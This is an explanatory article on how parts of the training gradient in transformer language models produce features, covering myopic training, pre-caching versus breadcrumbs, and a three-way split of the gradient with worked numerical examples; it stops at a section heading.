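# Tracing transformer features to the parts of the training gradient that produced them

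## Why it is puzzling that next-token predictors learn features the next token does not need

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, after each token, assign a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, usually aims only to improve these predictions. Yet researchers keep finding information in the trained networks that predicting the next token does not seem to require, such as the state of a game board or the number of tokens left in an answer. Two groups have studied which part of the training signal produces this information. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, removed one part of the signal and compared the resulting models with ordinary ones. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding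 the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divided the signal into three parts and estimated how much each contributed to individual features.

### Positions, layers and attention

A position is a place in the token sequence, and the layers are the successive stages of computation. The network first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for the token at each position. This embedding is the starting value of the position's running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream (many papers say "hidden state"). Every layer reads the stream through a linear map and adds its result back, so what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. We write r(i,k) for the value of the stream at position i after layer k. After the last layer, a final linear map turns the stream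 at position i into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the token at position i+1.

Each layer has two blocks, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time and sees nothing of the others. The attention block moves information between positions, and it is the only part of the network that does. It consists of several heads. At position i, a head computes a weight a(i,j) for every position j up to and including i; the weights are positive and sum to one. It then adds to the stream at i the vector

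Σ_{j ≤ i} a(i,j) · r(j,k−1) · W,

where W is a matrix belonging to that head. The condition j ≤ i, known as causal masking, means that position 7 can draw on positions 1 to 7 and never on position 8. Information therefore travels only forwards through the text. Whatever r(i,k) contains about later tokens is a guess from earlier ones, while anything stored at position i is open to every position after it.

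### The loss and its gradient

The loss is the number that training makes smaller. At position i it is

L_i = −log p(token i+1 | tokens 1 to i),

which is near zero when the model gave the actual next token a probability near one, and large when it gave that token almost none. The loss for a whole text is the sum L = L_1 + L_2 + … over its positions. The gradient of L is a list with one entry per weight in the network, and each entry states how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A training step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, and pretraining consists of a great many such steps.

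Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss, through every operation of the forward pass, to the weights. So if attention carried information from position 3 to position 9, the derivative of L_9 runs back through that attention step into the residual stream at position 3, and from there into the weights that computed that information.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it applies each layer's matrices a thousand times to a text of a thousand tokens. Wu and colleagues imagine a separate copy of the weights for each position and then set all the copies equal. The gradient for the shared weights is then the sum of the gradients for the copies. A change that helps the prediction at one position therefore alters the computation at every other position, whether or not it helps there.

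Researchers can block backpropagation at a chosen place with an operation called stop-gradient. It returns its input unchanged in the forward pass, and backpropagation treats that output as a constant. For example, y = x · x has value 9 and slope 6 at x = 3. With a stop-gradient on one factor, the value is still 9, but the slope is 3 because only the other factor counts as a variable. In a transformer, a stop-gradient on r(i,k) leaves every prediction unchanged and removes from the gradient exactly the contributions that would have passed through r(i,k).

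### Features as directions, and how probes find them

Rofin and colleagues use "feature" to mean a direction in the residual stream, given by a vector w with as many entries as the stream. The feature's value at position i and layer k is the projection ⟨w, r(i,k)⟩, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. Treating features as directions is a working assumption about how networks store information, and it does not always hold. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including models that arrange numbers along a spiral and the days of the week in a circle, of which a single direction captures only one coordinate.

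Researchers usually find a direction with a linear probe. They run the model on many texts for which the property is known, record r(i,k) each time, and fit a linear regression to predict the property from these vectors. The regression weights are the direction w. Rofin and colleagues fit a separate probe for each layer and position and score it by the Pearson correlation between predicted and true values, which is 1 for perfect linear agreement and 0 for none.

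A high score means only that a linear function can recover the property from the stream at that place, though people often take it to mean more. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the reasons for caution, three of which bear on where features come from.

Several groups have found that probes can recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, because a random transformation of the input still retains some information about it. A probe's score therefore needs a baseline for comparison, such as the score of a probe on an untrained network.

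The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving the probe a second task with random labels, which it could solve only by memorising. A linear probe for parts of speech was 97.2 per cent accurate on the real labels and 71.2 per cent accurate on the random ones. Memorisation could therefore account for most of the accuracy on the real labels, so the 26-point gap, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, is a better measure of what the representation contributed.

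A probe's success does not show that the model uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on data in which a linguistic property could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property from these models about as well as from models that needed it. This is also a small example of a network holding information that its training task did not require.

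Low scores are weak evidence too. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the consensus that a failed probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point. The result can depend on which property is probed. In a transformer trained on the board game Othello, according to Lee and colleagues, linear probes for whether a disc is black or white scored only 62 to 75 per cent. Probes for whether the disc belongs to the player about to move reached 99 per cent, so the information was in the stream, but encoded by player instead of by colour.

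### Useful and useless for the next token

Rofin and colleagues call a feature NTP-useless (useless for next-token prediction) if at least one optimal predictor works without it, and NTP-useful otherwise. An optimal predictor is one whose probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token given the text so far.

Suppose, for example, that every sequence opens with the letter A or B, continues with fifty flips of a fair coin, and ends by repeating the opening letter. When the next token is a coin flip, the best prediction gives heads and tails equal probability, whatever the opening letter was, so the feature "the sequence began with A" is NTP-useless at those positions. At position 51, the last flip, the next token is the opening letter, so the feature is needed to predict it. Whether a feature is NTP-useless therefore depends on the position and the task, but not on the particular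 network. A network may well store the opening letter at position 20, and the feature is still NTP-useless there.

Rofin and colleagues present the definition as informal, and it has two problems. If two features carry the same information, an optimal predictor can drop either one but not both, so each counts as useless by itself. The greater problem is applying the definition to natural language. Anyone can work out the optimal prediction in the coin example, and the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal. But nobody knows the true distribution of the next word in a novel, and almost any property of a text probably shifts the odds of some word slightly. For language, it is therefore better to treat the difference between useful and useless features as a matter of degree.

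### The puzzle

The prediction at position i enters the loss only through L_i, which depends only on the probability of token i+1. Space in the residual stream is also scarce. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single layer's feed-forward block typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, and all the layers share the stream. One would therefore expect training to fill the space at position i with whatever helps predict the next token and leave out the rest. Rofin and colleagues note that earlier studies found this on certain synthetic tasks.

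Contrary to this expectation, some models learn features that the next token does not need. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on transcripts of Othello games without telling it anything about the board or the rules. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Linear probes can recover the board state from this model, including squares that have no bearing on the next legal move. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) found that a model trained only to predict the next character of chess games represents the board state and estimates the players' skill.

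Similar results exist for ordinary text. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that language models linearly encode how much of their output is still to come, and *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) describes probes that predict the length and other attributes of a whole response from the prompt alone. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the hidden states of four models predicted the type of an upcoming story event before it began. Average precision was 0.19 to 0.28 higher than the frequency of each type alone would give, and this advantage generally shrank for events further ahead. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) approximated a model's predictions for later tokens from a single hidden state, with more than 48 per cent accuracy at some layers.

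Some of these findings are stronger evidence than others. Karvonen thinks the chess model estimates skill in order to predict the next character better, which would make skill NTP-useful, since strong and weak players choose different moves. Something similar could hold for the length of an answer, since long answers may well open differently from short ones, and for the next event in a story, which can affect the wording of the sentence before it. A feature may describe the whole text or the distant future and still help predict the next token. The Othello squares are stronger evidence because a researcher can use the rules to check that a square makes no difference to the next move. If the network represents that square anyway, the loss at that position cannot fully explain why.

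### What a feature does and where it came from

There are two ways to explain why a network has a feature. The first is to describe what the feature does in the finished model, by finding which later computations use it and how the output changes when a researcher removes it. Most work on the internals of transformers takes this approach, which Rofin and colleagues call teleological, meaning that it explains a feature by its purpose. The second is to find which training signal produced the feature.

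A feature may have an explanation by origin even when it has none by function. Suppose that in the coin example a probe finds the opening letter at position 20, but the finished model reads the letter directly from position 1 when predicting at position 51. Deleting the letter at position 20 then changes no prediction, so its function cannot explain why it is there. Its origin still might, because the loss at position 51 rewards weights that retrieve the opening letter, and the model uses the same weights at position 20.

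Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, give a partial history of its features. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) fits a crosscoder, a single dictionary of features shared across several checkpoints, and measures at which of them each feature matters for a grammatical task. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trains a series of sparse autoencoders, small networks that break the residual stream down into many rarely active features. It finds that features for single tokens are present from the first checkpoint, while those for broader concepts form gradually. These methods can show when a feature forms but not which parts of the gradient produced it, because each update sums the contributions of the losses at all positions and a checkpoint preserves only the running total.

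## Training language models without gradients to earlier positions

The most direct way to learn what one part of the gradient does is to train a model without it. Here, that part is the gradient that flows back through attention from losses at later positions to earlier ones. In an early argument that it matters, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), posted on the AI Alignment Forum, janus argued that this gradient trains the computation at early positions to help later predictions, not only their own next-token predictions. After "The Eiffel Tower", for example, the next word is almost certainly "is", yet language models begin to retrieve facts such as the tower's location at the name itself. janus expected trained models to give up some accuracy on the next token wherever doing so gained more accuracy on later tokens. Commenters added that this sacrifice depends on limited capacity,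 since a network with room for both computations need not choose between them.

Wu and colleagues turned this line of thought into definitions, a training method and a set of measurements.

### The gradient as a triangular table

As before, let each position i have its own copy of the weights, now written θ_i. Because of causal masking, the loss L_j depends on the copies θ_1 to θ_j and on none after them. The gradient then forms a table with one row for each loss and one column for each copy. For a text of three positions it looks like this:

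| | weights at position 1 | weights at position 2 | weights at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| loss at position 1 | ∂L_1/∂θ_1 | 0 | 0 |
| loss at position 2 | ∂L_2/∂θ_1 | ∂L_2/∂θ_2 | 0 |
| loss at position 3 | ∂L_3/∂θ_1 | ∂L_3/∂θ_2 | ∂L_3/∂θ_3 |

With the copies set equal again, the gradient is the sum of all the entries:

∇L = Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂L_j/∂θ_i.

An entry on the diagonal (j = i) measures how the computation at a position affects the prediction at that same position. An entry below the diagonal (j later than i) measures how it affects a later prediction, which it can do only through attention. The entries below the diagonal therefore train the model to compute information that helps later predictions. In the coin-flip example, storing the opening letter at position 20 cannot reduce L_20, but it can reduce L_51 if position 51 reads the letter from there, and the entry for L_51 and θ_20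 is the part of the gradient that encourages storing it. A text of 64 tokens has 64 entries on the diagonal and 2,016 below it.

Later work uses the same split. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, call the diagonal entries the prediction term and those below the diagonal the state term. *AlphaToken* (2026) applies the split to post-training, the training that follows pretraining, to assign a value to each token of a response. The table alone does not show where a feature came from, because the weights are shared across positions and the diagonal entries of other positions also change what position i computes. Rofin and colleagues later separated out this effect as a third route.

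### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues consider two explanations for why earlier positions contain information that is useful at later ones. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model learns to compute features at position i for use at later positions, even though they don't help predict token i+1. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict token i+1 are also the ones that help most later on, so later positions use what is already there. The opening letter in the coin example would be pre-caching. A feature recording that a text is in French would be a breadcrumb, since it helps predict the next word and every word after it.

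The hypotheses differ over what should happen when training drops the lower entries of the table. If breadcrumbs explain nearly everything, the model should lose little. To make this precise, Wu and colleagues define a myopic model as one whose weights θ̃ satisfy

θ̃ ∈ argmin_θ Σ_i L_i(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ),

where the last argument is the copy at position i and the others are the copies at the positions before it. In words: take the past as these weights have left it, and no other weights for the present position would predict the next token better. Minimising L_i over all the copies together would not do as a definition, because it would let the optimiser rearrange the past to suit position i, which is pre-caching.

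The myopia gap is the lowest loss any myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model can reach. It is a property of an architecture and a dataset together, so we can infer little from it about a particular trained network. The gap could also be small even if the ordinary model used much of its capacity to prepare for later positions, because dropping the lower entries has two opposing effects. It lets each position use all its capacity for its own token, which lowers the loss, but it leaves later positions with less precomputed information, which raises the loss. If both effects were large, they could nearly cancel.

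For that reason Wu and colleagues define a second quantity, the local myopia bonus of a trained model with weights θ*:

max_θ Σ_i [L_i(θ*, …, θ*) − L_i(θ*, …, θ*, θ)].

The bonus is how much predictions would improve if the weights at each position were chosen anew for that position's prediction alone, while still using the trained model's computations from earlier positions. A large bonus would mean that the model gives up accuracy at the current position to prepare for later ones.

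The definition of a myopic model includes any network that predicts as well as possible at every position, however much information it stores for later positions, because no other weights could improve its present predictions. The gap can therefore exceed zero only when the network cannot reach the best possible loss everywhere, which is the commenters' point about capacity. In practice, the experiments compare two training procedures, so a difference between them may also reflect how easily each one finds good weights.

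The training procedure, myopic descent, is gradient descent using only the diagonal entries. Wu and colleagues prove that it converges to a myopic model, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount and so has a single minimum. Transformers do not have such a loss, because swapping two hidden units in a feed-forward block, along with their connections, generally changes the weights but not the predictions, so a minimum has duplicates elsewhere. The proof also requires "forward bias", which means roughly that the loss depends more on the weights at the present position than on those at earlier ones. Without forward bias, the updates might never settle, because positions share weights and each update also changes the earlier computation that the present position is adapting to. The theorem is a reason to try myopic descent, but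 it does not guarantee that a transformer trained this way becomes the best myopic model, or even a myopic one.

### Where to cut the gradient

To drop the lower entries, a researcher has to place a stop-gradient somewhere in attention, and there are two natural places. Each attention head multiplies the stream r_j at position j by a matrix W_K to obtain a key, and by a matrix W_V to obtain a value. Position i compares a query of its own with the keys to set the attention weights a(i,j) on the values. Wu and colleagues detach the earlier stream before the multiplication. Writing sg for stop-gradient, they use, for every j before i,

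key_j = sg(r_j) · W_K and value_j = sg(r_j) · W_V.

The loss at position i can no longer alter what position j computed, but it still trains W_K and W_V to read position j better. Wu and colleagues justify this by treating both matrices as weights of the reading position, i.

Rofin and colleagues describe their myopic training as the same method, yet they place the cut after the multiplication:

key_j = sg(r_j · W_K) and value_j = sg(r_j · W_V).

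This version is stricter because the loss at position i can train the key and value matrices only through the key and value that position i computes for itself. A head therefore has to read earlier positions with matrices trained only on positions attending to themselves, although the query matrix is still trained through every comparison. Both versions prevent pre-caching, but the stricter one also removes some of the training signal for reading earlier positions. A loss gap measured with it, such as the one on children's stories, may therefore be larger for reasons unrelated to pre-caching, so the sizes of the gaps in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

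Some video generators are similarly trained without gradients to earlier blocks of video. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) starts from a training procedure that computes the stored keys and values of each finished block with gradient tracking switched off. Later losses can train how the model uses these keys and values, but not how it computes them. Keeping them differentiable would restore the missing gradient, but the backward pass would have to run recurrently through the blocks.

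### A sum of sines

Wu and colleagues first tried myopic training on an artificial task built to reward early computation. At each position n of a 64-step sequence, the model receives a random number x_n, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

y_n = z_n · Σ_{i=1}^{10} sin(10 · x_{n−i}) + (1 − z_n) · x_n.

The model only has to copy its input when the switch is off, but it needs the sines of the ten previous inputs when the switch is on. The sum starts at i = 1, so computing the output at position n never requires sin(10 · x_n), though computing each of the next ten outputs does if the switch at that position is on. Because the feature is useless for the immediate prediction at every position, the model cannot learn it through weight sharing between positions either.

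A two-layer transformer can solve the task efficiently by computing sin(10 · x_n) in the first layer at position n and adding ten such values in the second layer at later positions. If the first layer did not compute the sines, the second layer could still read the ten raw inputs, but its feed-forward block would have to compute a function of all ten at once.

When p is lower, the model uses the sine it computed in advance less often. At p = 0.01, the chance that none of the next ten switches is on is 0.99^10, or about 0.90, so the sine goes unused about nine times out of ten.

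Wu and colleagues trained two-layer models with a 128-dimensional residual stream on 30 million sequences for each value of p. They measured error with the Huber loss, which treats small errors quadratically and large ones linearly, and divided it by p because only that fraction of positions is hard. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26 on this measure.

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
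|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Ordinary training came close to solving the task at every p. Myopic training did little better than always answering zero, and no better at p = 1. Linear probe results on the ordinary models are consistent with the efficient solution. The embedding at position n encodes x_n but not sin(10 · x_n). After the first layer, a probe can recover sin(10 · x_n) but none of the earlier sines, and after the second layer it can recover those too. The earlier sines all lie along a single direction, as one would expect if the model stored their sum. The probes cannot have computed the sines from x_n, because the linear correlation between x_n and sin(10 · x_n) is below 10^−20.

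This is good evidence that the lower entries of the gradient can build a feature that doesn't help the immediate prediction, even one that goes unused nine times out of ten. It is weaker evidence about trade-offs, because preparing for later positions interferes almost not at all with the position's own task here. That task is often just copying, and 128 dimensions leave plenty of room for one extra number.

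Wu and colleagues also suggest that a transformer cannot do well on this task without pre-caching. That seems too strong, because there is a solution made entirely of breadcrumbs. The first layer at position n can read x_{n−1} from the previous position and compute sin(10 · x_{n−1}), which position n needs for its own sum. The second layer can then collect this value from position n and the nine positions before it, which gives exactly the ten sines required. Each position computes only what it needs itself. Myopic descent evidently did not find this solution, so the table shows how much the missing gradient affects what training finds, but does not establish what a myopic model could do in principle.

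Wu and colleagues also tested multiplication, a less artificial task. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits, written with the last digit first. Both kinds of training produced models that multiplied two numbers of up to three digits almost perfectly. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got the whole answer right 99 per cent of the time and the myopic model 26 per cent.

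Wu and colleagues then padded numbers of at most five digits with zeros, to a length of either five or ten. The extra zeros are trivial to predict, so the model can use those positions to compute the product. The ordinary model improved with the longer padding, but the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39 to 5 per cent. They attribute the drop partly to the longer input, which makes it harder to locate the relevant digits through attention. The ordinary model's improvement is therefore better evidence than the myopic model's drop that the ordinary model uses the extra positions for the product.

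### GPT-2 small

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from random weights on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset, each cut to 64 tokens. They trained an ordinary model, a myopic model and two others. The "local myopic" model gets its information about earlier positions from a frozen copy of the ordinary model and learns only to predict the next token from it. They used this model to estimate the local myopia bonus. The fourth model has no access to earlier positions.

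| Model | loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| ordinary | 3.28 |
| myopic | 3.40 |
| local myopic | 3.26 |
| no access to the past | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12, which means that the myopic model gave the correct token a probability about 11 per cent lower, on a geometric average, than the ordinary model did. Access to the past lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit. Wu and colleagues take this as support for the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

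The 94 per cent figure somewhat overstates the case. A later position can also read the embeddings of earlier tokens, which exist before any layer runs. Much of the benefit may come from seeing which tokens occurred, and that would support neither hypothesis. A model that could attend only to the raw embeddings of earlier tokens would be a fairer baseline than one that sees no earlier tokens.

The results by position are consistent with the myopic model lacking information prepared at earlier positions for later ones. On a long text from PG-19, a collection of books, it did better than the ordinary model at the start of the window, where there are few earlier tokens to draw on, but soon did worse. Over the whole text, the loss was 4.67 for the ordinary model and 4.77 for the myopic one. Since training used passages of only 64 tokens, neither model could learn to prepare for tokens further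 ahead than that.

The local myopia bonus was only 0.02, so predictions barely improved when a separate model supplied the representations of earlier positions and each position was used only to predict its own token. Any pre-caching in the ordinary model therefore seems to reduce its accuracy on the current token very little.

Monea and colleagues kept all the gradients but used separate vectors for predicting the next token and for carrying information to later positions. After every input token they inserted an extra token, at which the model makes its prediction. Later positions can read all earlier input tokens, but they can read the extra tokens only within a window of 64. Compared with a standard transformer trained on the same number of tokens, the modified model had a loss 0.042 lower at 53 million parameters and 0.068 lower at 1.678 billion, which suggests that the two roles conflict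 more as models grow.

However, the extra tokens nearly double the computation. Monea and colleagues therefore trained a control with the same extra tokens but with one vector again serving both purposes. Separation beat this control by only 0.019 to 0.021, with no upward trend across the five sizes, so the growth in the headline figure appears to come from the added computation. The remaining gain from separation is close to the 0.02 that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, but the data and methods differ too much to draw any conclusion from how closely the numbers match.

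### Larger models

To test whether the myopia gap depends on model size, Wu and colleagues used eight language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model with and without the lower entries on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of texts. The gap in loss grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models.

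Every run, including the myopic ones, started from an ordinary pretrained checkpoint, because 10 million short sequences are too few to train the larger models from scratch. The checkpoint already contained whatever features pre-caching had built. Myopic fine-tuning removes the signal that maintained those features but need not erase them, so the measured gap may be smaller than it would be for a model that never had them. It could also be larger, if a model that relies on prepared features needs more than 640 million tokens to adapt. The experiment shows that removing the signal makes existing models worse, and larger models more so, but it does not measure the myopia gap as defined.

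The training settings also varied with model size. The smallest models used batches of 512 sequences and the largest used batches of 64, so the largest took eight times as many steps over the same data, at a lower learning rate. The ordinary and myopic runs at each size had identical settings, so they can be compared fairly, but the number of steps could explain part of the trend across sizes.

Informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, give some independent support for the trend. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes four ordinary and four myopic transformers, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each architecture. Stopping gradients in attention reduced performance only minimally at 117 million parameters, and the reduction grew with model size. The post includes a caution against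 treating the experiments as strong evidence and has no figures, but the results agree with the small gap in GPT-2 and with the direction of the Pythia results.

Wu and colleagues also measured the two parts of the gradient at the public checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Throughout training, the sum of the diagonal entries had a larger norm (vector length) than the sum of the lower ones. They infer that the immediate next token dominates training. That is plausible for the model as a whole, but the norm is weak evidence about any one feature. A small gradient that pushes the same way for thousands of steps can do more to build a feature than a larger one that changes direction from batch to batch and mostly cancels out.

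## Splitting the gradient into three routes

Training with the gradient cut shows how a model performs without pre-caching, but not much about how a particular feature formed in an ordinary model. To study that, Rofin and colleagues choose one place in the network, position i after layer k, and split the gradient into three components by how it relates to the vector r(i,k) there. The direct component runs from the loss at position i through r(i,k) to the weights. The pre-cached component also runs through r(i,k), but comes from the losses at later positions. The shared component is the rest of the gradient, which reaches the weights without passing through r(i,k). An earlier paper by Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, *On the Emergence of "Useless" Features in Next Token Predictors*, distinguished three mechanisms of feature development by their role in next-token prediction.

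### The formulas and why they add up

Let L_j be the loss at position j, as before, and let L_j^sg be the same loss with a stop-gradient on r(i,k). The two are equal as numbers, but the gradient of L_j^sg lacks the part of ∇L_j that passes through r(i,k). The three components are

direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i^sg

pre-cached = Σ_{j ≠ i} (∇L_j − ∇L_j^sg)

shared = Σ_j ∇L_j^sg.

Positions before i add nothing to the pre-cached component, because causal masking keeps r(i,k) out of their predictions. The proof that the components sum to the full gradient takes two lines:

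direct + pre-cached = Σ_j (∇L_j − ∇L_j^sg) = ∇L − Σ_j ∇L_j^sg

direct + pre-cached + shared = ∇L − Σ_j ∇L_j^sg + Σ_j ∇L_j^sg = ∇L.

The proof doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so the identity holds even for an untrained transformer reading random tokens. It would also hold if we put the stop-gradient on a different intermediate value. No experiment could confirm or refute the identity, because the shared component is defined as what remains of the gradient after subtracting the other two components. Only the sizes and directions of the components are empirical.

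The chain rule gives a second way to write the two components that pass through r(i,k):

direct = Jᵀ · ∂L_i/∂r(i,k)

pre-cached = Jᵀ · Σ_{j > i} ∂L_j/∂r(i,k).

Here J is the Jacobian of r(i,k), a table of how fast each entry of that vector changes with each weight. Both components contain the same J, so they affect the same weights. They differ only in the second factor, which is how the losses respond to a change in r(i,k). If reducing the loss on the next token and reducing the losses on later tokens require opposite changes to r(i,k), the two components push the weights in opposite directions.

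To compute the components, Rofin and colleagues backpropagate each loss twice, once as usual and once with r(i,k) detached, and subtract one gradient from the other. They can reuse the ordinary gradients but need a new detached pass for every position and layer they examine. Each split covers the whole vector r(i,k), including all the features stored in it, so analyzing a single feature requires a further step.

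### An example with two positions

Consider a model with a single weight, a = 0.5, which it uses at two positions. The inputs are x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and the stream at each position is a single number:

r1 = a · x1 = 0.5 and r2 = a · x2 = 1.

Position 1 predicts r1. Position 2 predicts r2 + r1, where the added r1 represents attention. The targets are 0.5 and 3, and the loss at each position is half the squared error. The first prediction is exact, so L_1 = 0. The second prediction is 1.5, which is 1.5 below its target, so L_2 = 1.125.

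The derivative of each loss is the error times the rate at which the prediction changes with a:

dL_1/da = 0 · x1 = 0

dL_2/da = −1.5 · (x2 + x1) = −4.5.

Now put a stop-gradient on r1. Backpropagation treats r1 as a constant, so x1 drops out of the second derivative, which becomes −1.5 · x2 = −3. The first derivative is still 0. The formulas then give, for r1,

direct = 0 − 0 = 0

pre-cached = −4.5 − (−3) = −1.5

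shared = 0 + (−3) = −3

and the total is −4.5, as it should be. A negative gradient means that training raises a, and r1 rises with it, even though position 1 already predicts its own target perfectly. One third of the gradient comes from position 2 reading r1. The other two thirds come from position 2 needing a larger r2, which it can get only by raising the weight that also computes r1.

Describing the components as thirds of the total makes sense here because both non-zero components have the same sign, but components can also have opposite signs. If the target at position 1 were −4 instead of 0.5, the direct component would be 4.5 and the others would not change, so the total would be zero. The best possible weight would then be a = 0.5, a compromise between two positions that need different values. A finished model can therefore have a total gradient of zero and still have large components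 that cancel, so percentages of the total can mislead.

### What each label includes and leaves out

The labels depend on the chosen place. Repeating the calculation for r2 gives the same total but different parts:

| | direct | pre-cached | shared | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for r1 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 | −4.5 |
| for r2 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | −4.5 |

For r1, the shared −3 is position 2's direct learning. The −1.5 that is pre-cached for r1 is shared for r2. Monea and colleagues' two-way split has no shared remainder because it adds up all positions instead of singling one out. In this example, its prediction term is −3 and its state term is −1.5.

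In a deeper network, a gradient that counts as direct at one position can also train what an earlier position stores for it. Suppose that in the coin-flip example, where the model has to repeat the opening letter after fifty flips, position 51 uses its second layer to read the letter from position 20. The gradient of L_51 passes through r(51,2), then back through attention into r(20,1). The same gradient is direct for r(51,2) and pre-cached for r(20,1). In the split by position that Wu and colleagues use, it is an off-diagonal term in either case, because the loss and the weights belong to different positions. A large direct component at position 51 therefore shows that the feature helps predict the next token there, but position 51 may still have relied on information prepared earlier to compute the feature.

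The choice of layer matters just as much, because layer m at a later position reads r(i,m−1). Only layers above k therefore read r(i,k) or anything computed from it at position i. Layers k and below read position i at an earlier stage, and the gradient from those reads bypasses r(i,k).

Suppose again that position 20 writes the opening letter into its stream at layer 1 and position 51 reads it at layer 2. What a layer adds to the stream usually stays there, so a probe may also find the letter at position 20 after layer 4. The gradient that trained the model to store the letter is pre-cached for r(20,1) but shared for r(20,4), because it never passes through layer 4 at position 20.

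At the last layer, no later position reads the stream, so the pre-cached component is exactly zero for every feature, even if the model has stored information for later use. A pre-cached component that shrinks with depth may therefore partly reflect the definition. The label is most informative at the layer where the feature first appears, because every later use of the feature has to pass through that point.

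### The shared component as a remainder

Training builds a feature to predict the next token at one position, and the model also computes it at other positions because they share the same weights. Rofin and colleagues call this "circuit sharing". The shared component includes this mechanism, but also a good deal more.

We can say precisely what else it includes. Layer k+1 takes all its input from the streams after layer k. Every path from a loss back to a weight in the first k layers must therefore cross this boundary at exactly one position. If it crosses at position i, it belongs to the direct or pre-cached component for r(i,k). If it crosses anywhere else, it belongs to the shared component. So for the embeddings and the weights in layers 1 to k,

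shared for r(i,k) = the sum, over all positions m other than i, of the direct and pre-cached components for r(m,k).

The two-position table follows this rule, since the shared entry in each row equals the sum of the direct and pre-cached entries in the other row. The sum also includes the caching that bypassed r(20,4), which counts as direct at position 51, where it crosses the boundary after layer 4.

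The word "shared" can be misleading, as the sum-of-sines task shows. In the task's efficient solution, the first layer computes each sine purely for use at later positions. At position 30, however, only the gradient that passes through position 30 is labeled "pre-cached". The gradient that trains the same weights to compute sines at other positions, also for later use, is labeled "shared". There are more than sixty other positions, so for any one position, most of the gradient that builds this purely pre-cached feature may be labeled "shared".

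A large shared component can therefore arise in different ways. The feature may have helped predict the next token at other positions, or its presence at those positions may have helped with predictions at positions after them. Telling these cases apart would require splitting the shared component again, by the position where each path crosses layer k and the loss it came from. The shared component also tends to grow with the length of the text, because more positions contribute to it, unless their contributions cancel.

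### Weights that cannot change the feature

Only the embeddings and the first k layers compute r(i,k), so J is zero for any weight in a higher layer, and so are the direct and pre-cached components. The shared component contains the entire gradient for the higher layers and for the final map to token scores, including the part that comes from L_i. The gradient for these weights cannot change the feature at the current training step. The length of the shared gradient vector would therefore exaggerate its influence on the feature, and a measure of that influence has to exclude this part.

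The sum rule above needs an extra term for GPT-2 and other models that use the same matrix to look up embeddings and to score the next token. This is because gradient that reaches the matrix through the scoring also changes the embeddings, and therefore r(i,k). This gradient counts as shared at every position.

Higher layers can still affect the feature over several training steps, because they determine whether anything reads it. Suppose position 2 in the example has a reading weight c, so that it predicts r2 + c · r1. The original example had c = 1. If c starts at 0, the prediction doesn't depend on r1, so the pre-cached component for r1 is zero. The prediction is now 1 and the error is −2, so the gradient for c is −2 · r1 = −1. This gradient is entirely shared, because c acts after r1. One training step raises c above zero, and from then on L_2 also sends a pre-cached gradient to r1.

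A transformer has the same dependence. The pre-cached component is close to zero unless some later position already attends to position i and uses the information there. The gradient that first strengthens these reads from position i counts as shared, even if everything it later leads to counts as pre-cached. The components describe which route changes the weights at a single step, so their sum over training does not account for one route making another possible.

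### Sorting by content instead of by route

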